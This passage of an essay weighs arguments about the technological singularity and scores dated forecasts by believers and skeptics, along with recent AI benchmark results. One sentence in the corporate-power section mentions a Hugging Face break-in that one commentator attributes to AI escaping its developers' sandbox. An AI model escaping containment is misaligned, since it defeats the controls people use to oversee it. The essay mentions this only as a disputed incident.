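Some critics care more about the forecast's effect on public debate than about whether it is true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity "preposterous" in 2017 and said it distracts us from more pressing problems. He worried that people would become far too dependent on AI tools and give them more authority than they deserve. That could happen even with quite unintelligent machines.

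Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to pioneer virtual reality, makes a political objection. He argues that people create technology, rather than technology creating itself, and thinks a society has to believe this for its members to earn their own living and invent their own lives. Embracing the singularity, he says, would be "a celebration of bad data and bad politics". He is right that nobody should describe a company's decisions as if they were beyond human control. But Good argued only that an explosion would follow if somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine, and people can decide not to build it.

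Becker and Horgan connect the idea of the singularity with the power of the people who promote it. Horgan describes one of Becker's examples, a clip in which Altman says that climate change won't be particularly hard to deal with once we have a really powerful superintelligence. Horgan replies that AI is making the problem worse now, because data centres use so much energy and water. The distraction charge is most convincing here, because Altman sets a definite harm today against a benefit that depends on superintelligence arriving, working as hoped, and governments then doing what it recommends.

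Henry Farrell, a political scientist, gave another example in a 2023 article for The Economist. The main event at the British government's AI summit that year was about existential risk and AI's great promise, while other questions went to a sideshow called the AI Fringe. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell says he thinks a quarrel between two groups that both take superhuman AI seriously has pushed practical questions aside. One group fears superhuman AI, and the other, which includes Andreessen, wants to reach it faster. Farrell would rather hear from the eight billion other people whom AI will affect.

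The charge that fear of a singularity is a distraction can't support the baloney position, because it already assumes that a singularity won't happen or is unlikely. Someone who thinks one may be ten years away will see data centres and job losses as the lesser problem. Farrell's summit shows what one government put on its agenda, but not that ministers would otherwise have spent those two days on transparency and local communities.

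The complaint about corporate power doesn't have this weakness, because people can want outside control over AI companies without first deciding whether there will be a singularity. If Altman and Clark are right, a few companies are about to control an extraordinarily powerful technology. Even if they are wrong, those companies have vast amounts of money and, as Horgan says, close ties to a president who has cut the regulation of AI. Crowcroft blames the Hugging Face break-in on incompetent network security and Barrat blames it on AI escaping our control, but presumably both would like OpenAI to build a better sandbox.

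## Whose predictions have held up?

A forecaster's record is easier to check than their motives. To compare believers and skeptics fairly, we should check only the claims from either side that come with a date or a clear test. This excludes much of the argument, including Pinker's statement that there is "not the slightest reason" to expect a singularity, which has neither.

### The believers' dates

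| Forecaster | Forecast | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Didn't happen |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Hardware as powerful as the human brain by 2010 | Happened, on his own estimate of the brain's power |
| Hans Moravec, later | Human-level AI by 2040 | Open |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Missed in 2023 |
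| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The singularity not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | An AI that can do everything a person can by 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | The singularity by 2045 | Open |

Two of the forecasts about superhuman machines have passed their deadlines, and both were wrong. Good said only "more likely than not", so one miss doesn't prove his odds were unreasonable, but he was at least 26 years too early.

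Moravec's hardware forecast is the only success in the table. He estimated the brain's processing power at about 10 trillion calculations a second, and the fastest supercomputers passed that in the early 2000s. Human-level AI did not appear then, so the success is also evidence for Pinker's point that processing power doesn't produce a mind by itself.

*Is This the Singularity?* describes Vinge's deadline as only a few years past. It's fairer to count his forecast as a miss than a success. He wrote that people would have the technological *means* to create superhuman intelligence, and a defender could argue that the chips and neural networks of 2023 were those means, but on that reading the forecast could hardly have failed. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

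Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy rests partly on his own grading. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he put his success rate at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. In a comment signed with his name on Scott Aaronson's blog, Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, described some of Kurzweil's predictions as wildly optimistic and based on little more than extending exponential curves. But he added that many earlier ones had come true, certainly more than Norvig's own, and that over time he leaned more towards Kurzweil's side.

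Forecasts over a few months have missed too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later the figure was about 80% at Anthropic, which presumably uses AI more than most companies. He was still less wrong than anyone who thought AI would never write most of a company's code. AI researchers as a group have not leaned towards optimism in this way. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six milestones in their 2016 forecasts that they expected too early and six that they expected too late.

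### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who called the singularity a period rather than a point, has the best record on the skeptical side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to check them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. For some he also gave a year by which it would happen, and for a few he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

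In his eighth annual review, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges that his predictions held up "pretty well", though overall he was "a little too optimistic". He updated the list again in the middle of the year. There, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declares seven more of them safe ahead of time and counts 19 still open, none due before 2030. Here are some from both groups:

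| Event | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
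| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's predictions have clearly held up better than those of the car and rocket executives whose promises he was answering. He has also judged his own predictions fairly in at least one case. He originally meant his taxi prediction to cover only cars that run without human help, but he now counts Waymo's, whose remote staff can step in when a car can't handle a situation. Including them makes his prediction easier to refute.

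However, the form of the predictions makes Brooks's record look better. "No earlier than 2027" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so anyone pessimistic enough will score well. Brooks took a real risk only where he also named a latest year. He predicted that some big city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of failing.

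He also scores himself generously on language models. He had predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a correct prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But the prediction in his table was for something "beyond deep learning", and language models are a form of deep learning.

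Brooks's biggest surprise since 2018 was the exponential growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times in its first eight years. Eight years later the total was 582, a growth rate of 38% a year, which Brooks writes that he "certainly did not foresee". He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so this doesn't count against his score, but it shows that exponential growth can last longer than an experienced engineer expects.

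Most of his list has little to do with the singularity. A machine that designs better machines could exist even if electric cars were rare and household robots clumsy. Only the last three rows of the table come close to the subject, and those predictions are all still unresolved.

### From 3% to 92.5%

Some skeptics pointed to things AI couldn't do, and tests make such claims easier to score. The best-known is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet created in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw lines between blue squares and colour blue every rectangle that a line crosses. The puzzles require only the sort of knowledge a four- or five-year-old has, and each is new, so memorising the Internet doesn't help much.

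Language models did very badly on Chollet's ARC test at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that language models were on track to become AGI. By December, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet, as Willison (2024) quotes him, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. Soon afterwards he stressed how simple the test was. Passing it showed that a system had some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but was little indication of how close the system was to human intelligence.

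Chollet and his colleagues released a new version in March 2025 that is harder for machines but about as easy for people as the first, according to *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025). In May o3 scored 3.0% on it. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum took this as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. In July 2026 an AI system scored 92.5% on the same test.

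The skeptic was right about o3, because a system that fails puzzles most people can solve doesn't match people across nearly all intellectual work. But the 3% was one model's score at one time, and it gave no reason to expect a score above 90% fourteen months later.

FrontierMath tests mathematical skill closer to the top of human ability. Epoch AI had mathematicians write original problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, has research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected faulty problems in between. But the faults can't explain much of the rise, since a perfect solver would have scored 67% even if a third of the original problems had been impossible to answer.

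Neither result shows that a singularity has begun. A machine that scores 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 has caught up with people on puzzles that people find easy. On FrontierMath, it answers difficult questions that somebody else chose and that are known to have answers. Designing a better AI system also requires deciding what to try, running slow experiments and interpreting messy results. Both tests have a maximum score, so they cannot detect an intelligence explosion even if one is under way.

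The same goes for the reports of November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. A day later, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) called it a claimed proof, which is the safer description until mathematicians have examined it. VentureBeat says that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" but also that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If both are true, AI has crossed a threshold in mathematics, but not the one Good and Vinge wrote about.

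### Skeptics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2008 thought a singularity was probably a couple of centuries away, has changed his mind the most. He had speculated earlier, in his 1979 book on minds and machines, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

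In 2023 he explained his change of mind in an interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*. He had learned to program when computers were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program, and he thought it would take hundreds of years to make such systems think fluidly. Then computers beat the best chess and Go players, translated between languages, answered hard questions and wrote poetry. He was also shocked that language models do this by passing signals through their networks in only one direction, because he had never imagined that anything deep could come from such a design. He said the progress had "completely caught me off guard". Asked how soon machines would surpass people, he wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea.

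Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked. According to the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had voiced such worries privately since at least 2014, although he criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he called a singularity "very possible" but gave no date. Around 1993 he had written an essay asking who "we" would be in 2493. He later changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

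Hofstadter's evidence is about fluency, knowledge and speed. It's a good reason to give up the belief that human-level AI is centuries away. It has much less bearing on whether AI will improve itself in a runaway loop, which he doesn't discuss.

Aaronson's revision is more useful because he identified the mistake. In *The Singularity Is Far* he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away. He doubted that a singularity would come even by 2300, though he allowed for surprises. In a 2022 comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had considered it one of the stupidest ideas he'd ever heard that AI would emerge once computers had as much raw power as the brain, a view he associated with Kurzweil.

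In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson partly defends his younger self on the grounds that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, foresaw what happened. Yudkowsky, who had argued with him in 2009, expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks bigger. One reader concluded that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. Aaronson also recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the Internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

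But he also criticizes his own reasoning. He had believed he was being "radically uncertain" when he said AI might take thousands of years. In practice he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted that things would stay much the same. He concludes that nobody should use ignorance "as an excuse to default" to the view that little will change.

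Aaronson's old forecast hasn't failed, since 2300 is still a long way off, but he withdrew it because the evidence had changed. He doesn't now predict a singularity either. He says it isn't clear where AI is heading, and he doesn't know whether his colleagues are right that language models will soon reach a plateau. One future he considers in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* is that AI will "merely" change human life this century by as much as it changed over the last 20,000 years, which many people would call a singularity.

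Chollet has changed his view of what AI can do, as his reaction to o3 shows, but he still doubts the main method. His March 2026 interview on the Lightcone podcast (Lightcone, 2026) covered whether AGI could arrive by 2030. He thinks current systems may be hitting limits and that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach. His argument about bottlenecks would apply even if AGI came within a few years.

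John Horgan has changed his view the least. He admits that ChatGPT "caught me by surprise", but he stands by his 2008 verdict. That is consistent, because his argument then was about disease and how brains make minds, not about AI. But it also means that progress in AI alone would not count against him, and Good's argument is about AI.

### Skeptics who didn't

Others saw the same evidence and did not change their minds. Under Aaronson's post, a comment signed by the physicist Mark Srednicki defends Aaronson's original position. He wrote that he had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close, and he complained that ChatGPT couldn't multiply. He also proposed that a mathematical AI should be tested on whether it could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, starting from only the elementary facts the proof needs. The theorem describes how prime numbers thin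 out, and this proof of it is famously difficult.

Skeptics rarely commit to something so definite. The test is hard to run now because mathematicians published that proof in 1949, and it is probably in a language model's training data. New problems are a better test, and AI systems now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest ones. Srednicki's comment was reasonable in 2023 but therefore no longer describes what AI can do in mathematics. It could still be right about human-level AI in general.

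The skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum also predicted that within five years, many people who expect AGI within five years will realise they were wrong. This can be checked, at least roughly, in about 2030. The skeptic adds that some of them will avoid admitting it by declaring the latest model to be AGI. That may well happen, but the skeptic could also use this prediction to dismiss claims that AGI has arrived even if they are true.

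### A verdict in 2022

The 2022 LessWrong post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* added a "no singularity" school to Yudkowsky's three and compared their accuracy. It rated accelerating change and the event horizon as the most accurate and called the intelligence explosion "interestingly wrong". It judged the no-singularity view simply wrong, though fairly reasonable in the 2000s, and concluded that the world was already in a slow singularity.

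The post bases its case for accelerating change on how AI had advanced. Victories at Go attracted billions of dollars, and computers finally became powerful enough for that money to be well spent. Larger models acquired some abilities suddenly, as we might expect in an intelligence explosion, but one jump didn't cause the next. The post also appeals to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. An AI would need much more energy to become much more intelligent, so it couldn't do so within hours or weeks.

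One commenter argued that physical limits permit vastly more computing than anyone has today, and that a takeoff lasting a week instead of a day would still be an explosion. The post's author replied that the limits for ordinary computers are much tighter than those the commenter had used. Another commenter objected that there was, "in fact, no singularity at this point", so nobody could say which theory of it had been right. When pressed, the author said that in 50 to 100 years AI would change the world enough for the change to be called a singularity.

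That concession undoes the verdict, because if the transformation is still 50 years away, the post is a forecast and the "no singularity" school can't have lost yet. The school's milder version predicts stagnation only from around 2050, so nobody could have checked it in 2022. The case for the event horizon is even weaker, because it relies on chimpanzees' inability to understand people rather than on any observation of a superhuman machine. The verdict against the intelligence explosion was also premature, because AI had barely begun to help with AI research.

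### Why "not yet" isn't "never"

No singularity has happened so far, as skeptics predicted. How much this should count in their favor depends on when one was supposed to happen.

Suppose someone in 1965 thought there was a 50% chance that a singularity would ever come and that, if it did, it was equally likely in each of the next 200 years. After 61 years without one, and with no other evidence, their estimate should fall only to 41%. Someone who also started at 50% but spread the chance evenly over Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 should be down to about 13% by the end of 2026. Someone who expects a singularity in 2045 and no earlier has no reason to change their estimate because one hasn't come yet.

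Waiting can prove a predicted date wrong, and a long enough wait makes the singularity itself less likely, but it can't prove that the singularity will never happen. A lack of warning signs isn't very reassuring either, if Vinge was right. In a passage that Live Science quotes, he wrote that the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

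A missed date doesn't refute the mechanism behind a forecast. A surgeon in 1900 who predicted heart transplants by 1930 would have been 37 years too early but right that they were possible. Good's argument that a machine better than its designers could improve on itself contains no date. He guessed separately when people would build the first such machine, and only that guess has failed. To refute the mechanism, a skeptic has to show that returns to AI research fall too fast to sustain self-improvement, or that some bottleneck stops it.

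If believers hold that a missed date doesn't count against the mechanism, they can't treat a benchmark beaten ahead of schedule as confirming it. Fast progress on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath is strong evidence against the view that human-level AI is centuries away, and it makes Good's starting point more likely. But it doesn't show whether each improvement will make the next one easier.

Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029, and Vinge's range ends a year later. Unless the two sides agree on tests beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks, both may well claim in 2030 that the same machines support their view.
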